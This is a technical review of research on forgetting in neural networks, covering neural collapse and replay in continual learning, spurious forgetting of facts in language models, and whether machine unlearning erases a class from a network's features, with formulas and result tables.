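The loss has no direct effect on the part of the features outside S, because its gradient with respect to the features is a combination of output rows. In the model, only weight decay changes this part. If μ⊥(t₀) is the part of an old class's average outside S when collapse sets in at step t₀, then at step t

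μ⊥(t) = (1 − ηλ)^(t − t₀) μ⊥(t₀).

The ResNet-18 experiments on CIFAR-100 used a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0001, so each step multiplies this part by 0.99999. Each task took about 15,600 steps, enough to remove about 14% of it. If the same decay continued through all nine later tasks, about 25% of the first task's leftover average would remain.

Shrinkage alone wouldn't stop a probe from separating the classes, because the probe could use larger weights. The difficulty is that old images still vary within S, and this variation doesn't shrink with them. Lanzillotta and colleagues capture this with their ratio of squared distance to variance, which they call the signal-to-noise ratio. With s = (1 − ηλ)^(t − t₀) and β for the squared length of the current classes' centred averages, the ratio for two old classes is proportional to

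s² / (β + s²),

up to constant factors. If β = 1, the expression falls from 0.50 to 0.12 over those 100,000 steps.

Weight decay therefore shrinks the signal s, but it also limits the noise by keeping β from growing. Without weight decay, and with β constant, the old classes would stay as separable as they were when collapse began.

An experiment casts some doubt on the role of β. In the class- and task-incremental set-ups, β grew with each new task, which according to the formula should increase forgetting. The researchers traced the growth to the new output rows, which start out shorter than the trained ones. Initializing the new rows at the same length as the old ones stopped the growth but hardly changed forgetting or accuracy.

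### What a few old examples change

Replay makes the old classes part of the training data again, so the loss pushes their averages apart inside S. Lanzillotta and colleagues model the features of an old class as a mixture of two extremes:

φ(x) ~ π D_NC + (1 − π) D_OOD.

D_NC is the collapsed distribution that training on all the old data would produce, and D_OOD is the distribution of unseen data. The number π rises from 0 with no buffer to 1 with a complete one. If δ is the small variance left in the collapsed part, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to

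(r²β + s²) / (r²δ + β + s²), where r = π / (1 − π).

With very long training, δ and s go to zero and the ratio approaches a multiple of r². Any buffer that makes π greater than zero therefore preserves some separation.

That guarantee is weak when π is small, since r² is only 0.012 at π = 0.1, compared with 1 at π = 0.5 and 81 at π = 0.9. The model also doesn't give the buffer size needed for a given π. The theorem shows only that the separation needn't vanish, so the evidence that a small buffer is enough comes from the experiments.

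The paper also contradicts itself about how fast this protection grows. Lanzillotta and colleagues write that r² grows faster than linearly with buffer size when tasks share an output layer, and slower than linearly when each has its own. They later write that π does the opposite, growing slower than linearly with a shared output layer and faster with separate ones. Both claims could be true for shared output layers. If π grew as the buffer size to the power 0.75, for example, r² would initially grow as the buffer size to the power 1.5. But the claims conflict for separate output layers, because if π grows faster than linearly, r² must as well. The contradiction remains in the ICLR 2026 version.

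The mixture formula also has a flaw. In a true mixture, each image comes from one distribution or the other, but the paper calculates the variance as if every feature vector were a weighted average of samples from both. Correcting this changes the limit, but it stays above zero and still grows as π² while π is small. The main conclusion still holds if a mixture is a reasonable description.

### Why many boundaries fit the buffer

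Suppose two old classes have the features from the earlier example where the nearest-class-mean classifier failed. Class A's images lie at (4, 3) and (−2, −3), and class B's at (2, 3) and (−4, −3). Suppose also that training has collapsed the few stored images to their class averages, (1, 0) for A and (−1, 0) for B, while the other images have kept their spread.

As before, a boundary based on the first coordinate alone gets half of these other images wrong, while one based on the first coordinate minus the second gets them all right. But both classify every stored image correctly. Training on the stored images therefore doesn't favor the second boundary, because those images no longer vary in the direction that distinguishes the two boundaries.

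Lanzillotta and colleagues call the output layer under-determined because the stored examples collapse into a space of about K − 1 dimensions, while the full classes also vary in other directions. Changing the output rows along those other directions barely affects the training loss, but it can change the predictions for old images outside the buffer.

Calling the resulting boundaries arbitrary overstates the problem. In full neural collapse, each row of the output layer lines up with the average of its class's training examples, so the network would learn the first boundary in the example. That boundary is wrong in a predictable way because it doesn't account for how the rest of the class varies.

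A small buffer also gives an inaccurate average for a class, because the stored images tend to lie farther from the common centre than the class as a whole. In a one-dimensional example, if an old class has a true average of 2 but a buffer average of 3, and a new class has an average of −2, the boundary halfway between the two classes' averages moves from 0 to 0.5. Old images between 0 and 0.5 then get the new label.

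Even without this bias, a small sample gives an imprecise average. Lanzillotta and colleagues estimate that the typical error falls with the square root of the number of stored images, so halving it takes four times as many. They treat this as a rule of thumb, because training on the stored images also changes their features. In their measurements, the buffer and the full classes had different average features, and their features varied in a different number of directions, until the buffer held nearly all of the images.

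### Replacing the true statistics

To find out which of these errors matters, Lanzillotta and colleagues built new classifiers for the features of a network trained on Tiny-ImageNet. They used linear discriminant analysis, which assigns an image to the class with the smallest value of

(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

Here μ_c is the class average and Σ is the covariance, which describes how images of the same class vary. The inverse of Σ gives less weight to directions in which they vary a lot. In the two-class example, all this variation is along (1, 1), so the method gives more weight to (1, −1) and finds the boundary that classifies every image correctly.

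The first classifier used the true averages and covariance, calculated from all the data. Replacing the covariance with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, reduced accuracy sharply. This gives a nearest-class-mean classifier, so even perfect averages leave out much of the useful information. Replacing the true averages with buffer averages lowered accuracy further. When both the averages and the covariance came from the buffer, the classifier did worse than the network's own output layer.

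The last result shows that the output layer is hard to repair. The buffer's covariance is close to zero in many directions, so its inverse is very large there, and accidental differences between stored images can dominate the decision. The features may separate the old classes well, but finding the right boundary can require labelled data that is no longer available. A high probe score therefore doesn't mean that the lost accuracy could be recovered by fitting the output layer to the same buffer in a better way.

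### How far the assumptions hold

The test of whether forgotten data resemble unseen data measured only the part of the class averages that lies inside S. Two old classes whose averages have no component in S can still differ clearly outside it, while two unseen classes might not. Hess and colleagues support the assumption more directly. They found that training on a task eventually made little difference to how well the features separated its classes.

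*Lost or Hidden?* (2026) reports evidence for the opposite view. Applying a linear translation to the features of old tasks restored a substantial fraction of the information about concepts, such as those the network had used to recognise the old classes. Some of the apparent loss may therefore be a change in how the features encode the information. To decide between the two views, researchers would need to run the same test on classes the network had never trained on.

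The decay formula assumes that the loss never changes features outside S. This is exactly true if the features are a linear function of the input, because every update is then a sum of gradients that lie in S. In a deep network, changing one early weight can change the features both inside and outside S. The proof rules out updates along directions in weight space that affect only the features outside S, but not along directions that affect both.

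The rate of decay is also uncertain. In a simple L-layer network that turns negative values into zero and adds no constants, shrinking every weight by 1% shrinks the features by about L%, so they would decay much faster than the formula implies. But ResNets normalise their features between layers, which cancels changes in the size of the preceding weights. The 37% figure illustrates the formula and may be far from the rate in a real network.

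Classes can also have a low signal-to-noise ratio without overlapping. In the two-class example, the squared distance between the averages is 4 and the variances add up to 36, so the ratio is 0.11, yet a straight line separates the classes perfectly. The ratio counts variation in every direction, including those a classifier can ignore. It gives a lower limit on separability, so old classes may be easier to tell apart than the theory suggests.

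The theory also describes the end of training and leaves out the first steps of a new task, when accuracy on old tasks often drops most. Lanzillotta and colleagues trained each network until more training no longer helped, and found that collapse appeared quickly, especially in pre-trained networks. But the theory may not apply to a network that sees each example only a few times.

The assumption that the averages form a regular simplex seems less important than the others. In the test with only ten features, there were too many classes for a regular simplex to form, and the angles between the averages varied much more than usual. The features still shrank towards their averages, the output rows still lined up with those averages, and the gap between output and feature forgetting remained. The gap therefore seems to come from the collapse of the stored examples, however the averages are arranged.

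### Protecting old features and learning good ones

A network can avoid feature forgetting and still lack the features that would best separate classes it never trained on together. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) tested this with networks that trained on four portions of data in sequence. Increasing the buffer to 30% of the examples closed only half the gap in probe accuracy between these networks and networks that trained on all the data so far at once. A small buffer may preserve old features without letting the network learn the best ones.

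*Replay can provably increase forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) shows theoretically that adding old examples sometimes worsens forgetting in models with more parameters than their data require. This is consistent with the guarantee about features, because features can stay partly separated while predictions get worse.

### Changing the output layer

One alternative is to replace the output layer with a nearest-class-mean classifier, which assigns each input to the class whose average features are closest. The replay method iCaRL does this, computing the averages from the stored examples. It also uses distillation, which penalises changes in the network's earlier outputs. *Understanding Replay Generalization in Continual Learning* (2026) cautions that these differences make forgetting work differently in iCaRL than in plain replay. Lanzillotta and colleagues still found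 a gap between output and feature forgetting with iCaRL.

In their theory, replacing the output layer with averages from stored images should make little difference once the network has fully collapsed on balanced data, because the output layer already picks the class with the nearest average. Łapacz and colleagues got a much smaller drop in accuracy with these averages, but much of that benefit probably came from removing their output layer's bias towards the newest classes.

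Another approach is to choose the output rows in advance and never train them. *Class-incremental Learning with Pre-allocated Fixed Classifiers* (2020) places the rows at the corners of a simplex and reserves some for future classes, so the rows for old classes don't have to move when new classes are added. A simplex in d dimensions has d + 1 corners, so 512 features allow 513 classes. According to *CoReS* (2021), earlier experiments found that even random fixed rows worked almost as well as trained ones.

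Fixed rows can also make predictions more stable. In *Fixed Random Classifier Rearrangement for Continual Learning* (2024), predictions for one task, measured at five points in training, varied less with a fixed output layer than with a trainable one. *Scalable Class-Incremental Learning Based on Parametric Neural Collapse* (2025) adds corners to the simplex as classes arrive, so the number of classes doesn't have to be set in advance. *Rethinking Continual Learning with Progressive Neural Collapse* (Wang et al., 2026) also expands its set of targets, and uses distillation to balance moving the old classes' targets against fitting the new classes to theirs.

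These methods stop the output rows from drifting, but they don't add information about old images outside the buffer. The earlier layers must move the features to fit the fixed rows, and a few stored images may not keep the features of the rest of their class in the right place. Most of the methods also encourage neural collapse, and Lanzillotta and colleagues attribute the output layer's errors to the strong collapse of stored examples. They suggest preventing the stored features from becoming so concentrated and so far from the centre, but they haven't tested a method that does this.

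Storing the missing statistics would take little space. A covariance shared by all classes contains 131,328 distinct numbers for 512 features, about as many as 43 CIFAR-100 images. But it would have to be computed while the old data was still available, and the features change with every later task. Unless some method updated the stored covariance too, it would describe features that the network no longer produces.

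## Why can a language model stop stating facts that it still stores?

A language model can stop stating a fact because training on new facts moves its hidden states towards other answers, even though they still contain the information that distinguishes the old facts from one another. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, named this loss of accuracy without loss of knowledge spurious forgetting. When a probe recovers information about an old task from an image classifier, much of that information could have come from training on other tasks. Experiments with invented facts avoid this problem, because a model can't work out one invented person's birthplace from facts about other people.

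### Old answers that come back

Zheng and colleagues invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. They trained a language model from scratch on short biographies of 100,000 of them, then taught it to answer questions about people from that group. Finally, they trained it on questions about 20,000 people who did not appear in the biographies.

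In the first 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To test whether the model still stored the answers, the researchers took checkpoints from throughout training, trained each for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half, which covered different people. Checkpoints from the first 150 steps got nearly 100% right, and the one from the end of training got 96%. Each person's attributes were random, so the model could not have learned the answers to the second half from the first.

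The test shows that the facts survived somewhere in the weights, but not that a linear probe could have read them from the last layer's features, because the extra training could change every layer. As a repair, the extra training also needs a lot of data, since half of the old questions cover tens of thousands of people.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a task. The first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same directions as learning the old questions had, which the researchers interpret as undoing that learning. Later steps changed the lowest layers in nearly perpendicular directions. The shift in hidden states also seemed to start in the lowest layers and accumulate through the higher ones.

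They therefore froze the input embeddings and the seven lowest layers during the last stage, and stopped once accuracy on the new questions passed 99%. This raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%. Four other methods that store no old questions reached at most 23% on the old questions, with the same accuracy on the new ones. Storing 20% of the old questions and mixing them into training gave 77%.

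Their evidence about the features is harder to interpret. They tracked the hidden states along their main direction of variation and found one shift between steps 100 and 150 and another after step 200. These shifts nearly cancelled out over the whole stage, but accuracy on the old questions stayed low, so movement along that direction can't explain the final loss of accuracy.

### Forgetting that partly reverses itself

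Zheng and colleagues needed old questions to recover the old answers, but Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, found a setting in which old answers return while the model trains only on new facts. They randomly split the possible answers for each attribute into two halves. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 2,000 invented people with answers from the first half (group A) and 2,000 with answers from the second (group B), then fine-tuned it on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second half.

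Accuracy on group A collapsed to 12% in about 50 steps, before the model had learned half of the new facts. It then partly recovered, although training included no one from group A, and gradually declined to 29% by step 1,200. Group B was mostly unaffected. That transformer had only attention layers. In a version with the feedforward layers that language models normally have, accuracy on group A fell to 53%, rose to 93% and gradually declined to about 75%. When the new people's answers came from both halves, accuracy declined only slowly, to 94% after 1,000 steps.

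At the lowest point in the attention-only model, the right answer still ranked first among the answers in its own half for 86% of the old facts. When the model got one of these facts wrong, it had ranked an answer from the other half higher.

### A memory whose keys overlap

Palit and colleagues explain this with an associative memory, a small network that maps keys to values. A key represents a question about one subject, and its value is the answer. The key for fact i is

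k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i,

where μ is a unit vector common to all facts, e_i is a random unit vector for that fact alone, and α sets how much the keys have in common. Keys in a real model overlap too, since every question about a birthplace uses similar words. The network computes a hidden state and then the logits:

h_i = W₁ k_i, logits = W₂ (√d h_i / ‖h_i‖).

Here d is the number of coordinates in the hidden state. Dividing by the length of h_i simplifies the normalisation step before a language model's output layer.

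Suppose the network trains on n new facts, and let g_b be the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state of new fact b. A step of size η moves the hidden state of an old fact a by

Δh_a = −(η/n) Σ_b (k_b·k_a) g_b.

Mai and colleagues used the same formula to explain how fine-tuning on some classes can improve the features of others. In this model, the random parts of any two keys are almost perpendicular, so k_b·k_a is close to α for every pair. With ḡ for the average of the gradients,

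Δh_a ≈ −ηα ḡ.

The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old hidden states move by the same vector, a common shift.

The shift is large only if the new facts' gradients point in similar directions. At first, the network spreads its predictions for the new keys over both halves of the answers, but the correct answers are all in the second half. Training on any new fact therefore moves probability towards the second half. It also moves probability towards that fact's own answer within the half, but these effects differ between facts and mostly cancel.

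A common shift acts as a logit offset, so it raises the second-half answers for all the old facts at once. Suppose the right answer to a question about group A leads the best second-half answer by 3, and the shift adds 4 to every second-half logit. The network now gets the question wrong by 1, but the right answer's lead over other first-half answers hasn't changed. In group B, the right answer and its closest rivals rise together.

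### How normalisation pulls the shift back

Normalisation matters because it changes which movements of the hidden state reduce the loss on the new facts. It doesn't change which answer scores highest, because dividing a hidden state by its length multiplies all its logits by the same positive number.

The hidden state of a new fact consists of a part of length s along the shift and an individual part of length σ. After normalisation, the individual part is proportional to σ/√(s² + σ²), so a longer shift weakens its influence on the logits. Early in fine-tuning, the individual parts favour wrong answers. For example, one might give a wrong answer a logit 4 higher than the right answer's. If both answers are in the second half, the shift adds equally to both logits. If they are also the only two answers, the loss is 4.0 without a shift. A shift twice as long as the individual part reduces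 the wrong answer's lead to 1.8 and the loss to 1.9, so training makes the shift grow.

Once the network has learned the fact, the individual part gives the right answer a lead of 4. The same shift now raises the loss from 0.02 to 0.15, so training shrinks the shift. Because old and new keys both contain μ, this also moves the old hidden states back, and the model gives the old answers again.

If all new facts have the same s and σ, the shift changes at the rate

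ds/dt = α√d · σ(σγ_sh − sγ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^{3/2}.

The number γ_sh measures how much the shared direction favours the right answers to the new facts over the network's current predictions, and γ_ind measures the same for the individual parts. The shared direction can move probability between the halves but can't raise one answer above another within a half, so γ_sh soon falls to about zero. From then on, the shift grows while γ_ind is negative and shrinks once it is positive. Without normalisation, the shift's rate of change is αγ_sh alone, and nothing reverses the shift.

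The reversal is delayed because the model learns individual facts slowly. A new fact's own gradient moves its hidden state with weight 1/n, while the average gradient moves it with weight α. In the simulations, n was 128 and α was 0.5, so the average gradient had 64 times the weight of the fact's own gradient.

Palit and colleagues removed each ingredient in turn. As the keys shared less, the collapse slowed until only gradual forgetting remained. When the new answers came from both halves, the old hidden states still moved together nearly as far, but the push towards the new answers' half was a tenth as strong, and forgetting was again only gradual. Without normalisation, the old answers collapsed and never came back.

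Recovery is incomplete even with all three ingredients. The force that undoes the shift weakens as the errors on the new facts disappear. The output layer also keeps some of the bias, though freezing that layer during fine-tuning raised the recovered accuracy only from 56% to 61%.

### Removing the shift from trained networks

To test this explanation in the transformers, Palit and colleagues averaged the change in logits over all old facts about the same attribute, then subtracted that average from each fact's logits. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline. In the version with feedforward layers, the lowest accuracy rose from 53% to 99%. The correction requires the old facts and their original logits, so it is useful for diagnosis but is not a practical repair.

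The common shift explains only part of the collapse, since keeping only the average change produced a smaller collapse than the real one. The shift brings the model close to getting many old facts wrong, and changes specific to each fact then cause the errors.

They then tracked 422 real facts in OLMo 2 1B, a pre-trained language model that got 87% of them right before fine-tuning. In one run, they fine-tuned it on facts about invented people, with randomly chosen employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages. In another, they used real products whose manufacturers the model had not learned. No answer in the fine-tuning data began with the same token as the answer to a tracked fact.

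A real model answers many kinds of prompt, so there is no single set of hidden states to average, and the researchers edited the weights instead. For each weight matrix in the transformer's layers, they calculated the change since the start of fine-tuning and removed its top singular component, the pattern that accounts for the most change. As a control, they removed a random pattern of the same size.

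| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, top pattern removed | Old facts, random pattern removed | New facts, as trained | New facts, top pattern removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% | 66% |

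The edit restored many old answers but removed many new ones. Still, it did more than return the model to an earlier point in training. At 34% accuracy on the new facts, an edited model got 88% of the old facts right, compared with 73% for the model during ordinary training on real products.

Without the edit, old answers recovered only in the run with invented people. Palit and colleagues suggest that a product's name, such as a car's, can indicate its maker, so the shared direction remains useful for the new facts and training does not remove it. An invented person's name provides no such clue. This explanation is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in other ways.

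### Do the two explanations agree?

In both explanations, the damage is more in the hidden states than in the output layer. In the associative memory, the output rows for group A's answers changed by only about 5% during the collapse. In the attention-only transformer, 84% of the shift came from the attention weights that determine what information the model copies between tokens, rather than from those that determine which tokens it attends to. Zheng and colleagues compared layers by depth and found the most distinctive changes near the bottom. The two findings are compatible but don't confirm each other.

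Both studies also found less forgetting when the model had fewer new people to learn about. Zheng and colleagues saw little spurious forgetting with 20 or 200 new people per task, but clear forgetting with 2,000. In Palit and colleagues' transformer with feedforward layers, accuracy on the old facts never fell below 90% with 125 or 250 new people.

Palit and colleagues suggest that a shift towards the new answers may be one form of lost task alignment, but such a shift doesn't readily explain the original result. Zheng and colleagues drew the new people's attributes from the same lists as the old people's, so the new answers were not concentrated in a separate region. In Palit and colleagues' experiments, that condition led to a slow decline, not a collapse. One possible reason the results differ is that Zheng and colleagues taught the facts and the question format in separate stages, which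 may have left the connection between them easier to break.

The attempts to undo the damage also had different results. Zheng and colleagues subtracted a scaled copy of the early weight changes, which brought accuracy on the old questions to only 23% when they required more than 99% on the new ones. The edit to OLMo would not meet that requirement, because it cut accuracy on the new facts to 66% or less.

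### When a different prompt works

A different prompt can sometimes restore a lost ability without any change to the model's weights. Palit and colleagues cite Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, for this finding.

Whether a language model states a fact it has learned can depend on the prompt. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught the language model Pythia-410M the capitals of invented countries, using only sentences such as "The capital of X is Y." The model completed such sentences correctly 99.5% of the time, but never gave the right answer after "- Capital of X:". When the researchers replaced the layer 4 hidden state just before the answer with the state from the sentence prompt, accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. Adding a single direction to the state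 gave 92.1%, while a random state of the same length did not help.

A state taken from a question about a different country worked almost as well, at 95.1%, so the transplanted state didn't need to contain the answer. The rest of the model could supply it. With the failing prompt, the model may never retrieve the capital. A probe on its last-layer features would then find nothing, even though the weights store the fact. In the common shift at the output layer, by contrast, those features still distinguish the old facts. Jang and colleagues did not study facts that later training had made inaccessible, so their result shows only that such a retrieval failure is possible.

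### When facts are erased

The slow erosion in Palit and colleagues' experiments is closer to real loss. Besides the common shift, each old hidden state moves according to how its key overlaps with individual new keys, and nothing in the model reverses these movements. When the associative memory got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer to the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer to a randomly chosen new fact.

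*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same dependence on similarity in the pre-trained model Qwen 2.5-1.5B. Fine-tuning on a mixture of known and unknown facts lowered the model's accuracy on other known facts from a peak of 93% to 78%. Accuracy held at 96% when the training data contained only facts it already knew.

Kaplan and colleagues then taught the model the countries of invented places. Training on a million names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, reduced accuracy on known facts by 39 points. Training on a million random identifiers reduced it by at most 4 points. In their explanation, learning a new fact changes an old fact's logits in proportion to the overlap between the two keys. The small loss with random identifiers indicates that the model had not run out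 of capacity, so similarity was the more likely cause of the larger loss. But they leave open whether the old facts were gone or only harder to retrieve. Training on some of the lost facts and testing on others, as Zheng and colleagues did, would help to settle this.

A model can also run out of room to store information in its weights. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, fine-tuned small language models on Spanish while penalising changes in their predictions on text the models had generated themselves. A model pre-trained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pre-trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. These results concern average loss rather than individual facts, but they suggest a limit on recovery, since no prompt or new output layer can restore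 information that the weights no longer hold.

Replaying old examples protects against the common shift better than against erosion, because the replayed facts counteract a shift that affects every old fact but not the changes specific to each fact that isn't replayed. When Palit and colleagues replayed 16 of the associative memory's 128 old facts, the lowest accuracy on the other 112 rose from 17% to 50%, but the final accuracy rose only from 54% to 62%. The self-generated text that Marek and colleagues used may work better because it samples from everything the model has learned instead of repeating a fixed subset.

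### From invented facts to ordinary fine-tuning

Invented biographies let researchers know exactly what a model has learned, but their facts differ from most knowledge because they are unrelated to one another and appear in a limited set of sentence patterns. A real fact often follows from others or occurs in many contexts, which could give the model several ways to retrieve it. The experiments with biographies also provide little evidence about skills such as writing code, which have no single answer to move towards or away from. Palit and colleagues tested only one pre-trained model, scored only the first token of each answer, and expect recovery through normalisation to be weaker on real data.

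Kaplan and colleagues ran a test with more typical data, fine-tuning Qwen on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions paired with responses. Accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points below the highest level reached in any of their runs. Penalising changes in the model's predictions limited the fall to 1.7 points. They did not separate logit changes shared across facts from those specific to each fact, so it is unclear how much of the 7.4-point loss a shared shift could explain.

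## Does training a network to forget something remove it from the features?

Training a network to forget a class usually leaves the class recognisable from the features, but so does retraining the network without that class. Machine unlearning is training meant to make a network behave as if it had never seen certain data, such as photographs someone has asked a company to delete. Researchers compare the result with a network retrained from scratch on the remaining data, but retraining is slow. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) needed about 78 hours to retrain an image classifier without 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while the fastest unlearning methods took about half an hour.

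Researchers usually test unlearning by checking the network's outputs. The network should stop recognising the forgotten class, stay accurate on the others and withstand a membership inference attack, which tries to tell from the outputs whether an example was in the training data. A network can do well on all of these tests even if its features haven't changed.

### Forgetting with the output layer alone

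*Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that lowering the forgotten class's bias term in the output layer can alone cut accuracy on that class to zero. An unusually low bias term also reveals which class someone tried to remove.

Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, built a more convincing imitation of a retrained network. (They are a different group from the Jeon and colleagues who studied camera traps.) They took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, froze everything except the output layer, and trained that layer to reproduce the original probabilities with the forgotten class c left out:

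p′_k = p_k / (1 − p_c) for every other class k.

If the original network gave a photograph 96% for aeroplane, 3% for bird and 1% for ship, the new target is 75% for bird and 25% for ship. Training took 6.2 seconds. Of the six methods compared, this one came closest to the retrained network on the membership inference attack and second closest in its output probabilities, although it erased nothing from the features.

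Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) found in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* that established methods can work in the same way. Seven of these methods, when limited to updating the output layer, cut accuracy on one CIFAR-10 class from 94% to 0.01% or less and kept accuracy on the other nine above 93%. When the methods could change the whole network, the output-layer weights for the forgotten class still turned away from that class's average features, while the weights for the other classes stayed aligned with theirs.

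Gao and colleagues analyze a network in full neural collapse that is trained to raise its loss on the forgotten class and lower it on the rest. They derive that if the features stay fixed, the forgotten class's output-layer row ends up pointing away from its average feature vector μ_c, and every other row becomes a mixture αμ_i + βμ_c. For example, with ten classes whose averages have length 1, the dot product of any two different averages is −1/9. If w_c = −0.5μ_c, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, an image of the forgotten class scores −0.5 for its own class and 0 for each of the others. An image of any other class scores 0.89 for its own class and 0.06 for the forgotten one, so the network still classifies it correctly.

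Models that match images to text show a similar discrepancy. *Machine Unlearning in Hyperbolic vs. Euclidean Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that unlearning broke the link between a concept's images and its words, but a linear classifier could still separate the images.

### The retrained network as the baseline

Gao and colleagues also trained linear probes on all the classes, including the forgotten ones. They compared several unlearning methods. Random labelling fine-tunes the network on forgotten images with random labels. SalUn does the same but changes only the weights that matter most for those images. SCRUB trains the network to move its outputs away from the original ones on forgotten images and keep them close on the rest. NegGrad+ raises the loss on forgotten images while lowering it on the others. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten classes.

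| Network | CIFAR-10, 1 class forgotten: output | Probe | CIFAR-100, 10 classes: output | Probe | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes: output | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 75.9% | 75.9% | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Retrained without the classes | 0.0% | 77.4% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 0.0% | 30.4% |
| Random labelling | 0.0% | 92.5% | 0.0% | 72.1% | 1.0% | 57.8% |
| SalUn | 0.0% | 92.6% | 0.1% | 72.7% | 3.4% | 56.5% |
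| SCRUB | 0.0% | 74.8% | 0.3% | 66.9% | 5.5% | 56.9% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0% | 67.1% | 0.3% | 62.3% | 0.0% | 54.7% |

A probe on the retrained network recognises the forgotten CIFAR-10 class 77% of the time, even though the network was never trained on that class. Features that the network learned from birds and ships also help to distinguish aeroplanes, and the probe learns the label "aeroplane" from its own labelled examples. Cai, Kim and Joo (*Forgotten but Recognizable*, 2026) checked that these general features come from training. On CIFAR-100, their probe recognised removed classes 75.5% of the time in a retrained network but only 4.6% of the time in a randomly initialised one.

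Unlearning should therefore be judged by how far probe accuracy exceeds the retrained network's, not by whether it exceeds chance. This is the same comparison as with the network that skipped one task in continual learning. On CIFAR-10, random labelling and SalUn preserve about nine tenths of the difference in probe accuracy between the original and retrained networks, while SCRUB and NegGrad+ fall below the retrained network's accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, all four methods stay much closer to the original network's accuracy.

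When Gao and colleagues removed a single CIFAR-100 class, the probe unexpectedly recognised it more often in the retrained baseline networks (85.2%) than in the originals (75.0%). One possible reason is that a retrained network has fitted the training images of the other classes tightly but not those of the removed class, so the probe assigns the removed class too large a region of feature space. The probe was also about two percentage points less accurate on the remaining classes than the retrained network's own output.

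The baseline also depends on the probe. For a ResNet-18 with one CIFAR-10 class removed, retrained networks scored 77.4% in Gao and colleagues' test, 45.1% in *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026), and at most 41% when Jeon and colleagues trained a new output layer on 2% of the data. But in all three studies, some methods scored well above that study's baseline. SalUn and random labelling exceeded 82% in Jeon and colleagues' test, and four of the seven methods Yong and colleagues tried scored between 70% and 83%.

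### Building the baseline into the score

Jeon and colleagues turn the comparison into a single number, the information difference index (IDI). Let Y be 1 for images of the forgotten class and 0 for all others, and let I(Z_ℓ; Y) be the mutual information between Y and the features at layer ℓ, meaning how much those features reveal about Y. Then

IDI = Σ_ℓ [I_unlearned(Z_ℓ; Y) − I_retrained(Z_ℓ; Y)] / Σ_ℓ [I_original(Z_ℓ; Y) − I_retrained(Z_ℓ; Y)].

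On the index used by Jeon and colleagues, the retrained network scores 0 and the original scores 1. A negative score means that the features contain less information about the forgotten class than the retrained network's do. To estimate the information at a layer, Jeon and colleagues freeze the network up to that point and train fresh copies of the later layers to tell the forgotten class from the rest. These trained layers act as a nonlinear probe, and the index subtracts the retrained network's result as a baseline.

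| Network | CIFAR-10, 1 class forgotten: output accuracy | IDI | ImageNet, 5 classes forgotten: output accuracy | IDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0 |
| Random labelling | 0.1% | 0.83 | 0.0% | 1.00 |
| SalUn | 0.0% | 0.94 | 10.3% | 0.34 |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | −0.06 | 0.7% | 0.52 |
| COLA (acts on the features) | 0.0% | 0.01 | 0.0% | 0.04 |

The network with only a new output layer scores exactly 1 because its features are unchanged. SCRUB matches the retrained network on CIFAR-10 but keeps half of the difference on ImageNet, so success on a small dataset is a poor guide to success on a larger one. A network can score near zero and still differ from the retrained one, because a surplus at one layer can cancel a deficit at another.

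*RULER* (2026) tested unlearning of individual training records, rather than whole classes, by comparing the resulting networks with one retrained without those records. Five methods passed the output tests but left statistically significant traces in the internal layers. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and Kim (2026) likewise conclude that most of 12 unlearning methods for image classification suppress a class at the output but preserve its features.

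### Similar features and recognisable classes

Kim and colleagues measured whether an unlearned network's features resemble those of a retrained one, rather than whether a probe can recognise the class. They removed 100 random ImageNet classes from a ResNet-50 and used CKA to compare features on other datasets. They also classified images from those datasets by their nearest neighbours in feature space. The last two columns are for Office-Home.

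| Network | Output accuracy, forgotten classes | Output accuracy, other classes | CKA similarity to retrained network | Nearest-neighbour accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.1% | 76.5% | 0.90 | 80.3% |
| Retrained | 0.0% | 75.6% | 1 | 77.3% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.0% | 76.9% | 0.92 | 80.3% |
| DUCK | 0.9% | 74.5% | 0.91 | 79.8% |
| SCRUB | 1.1% | 65.7% | 0.69 | 74.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.5% | 11.3% | 0.08 | 29.7% |

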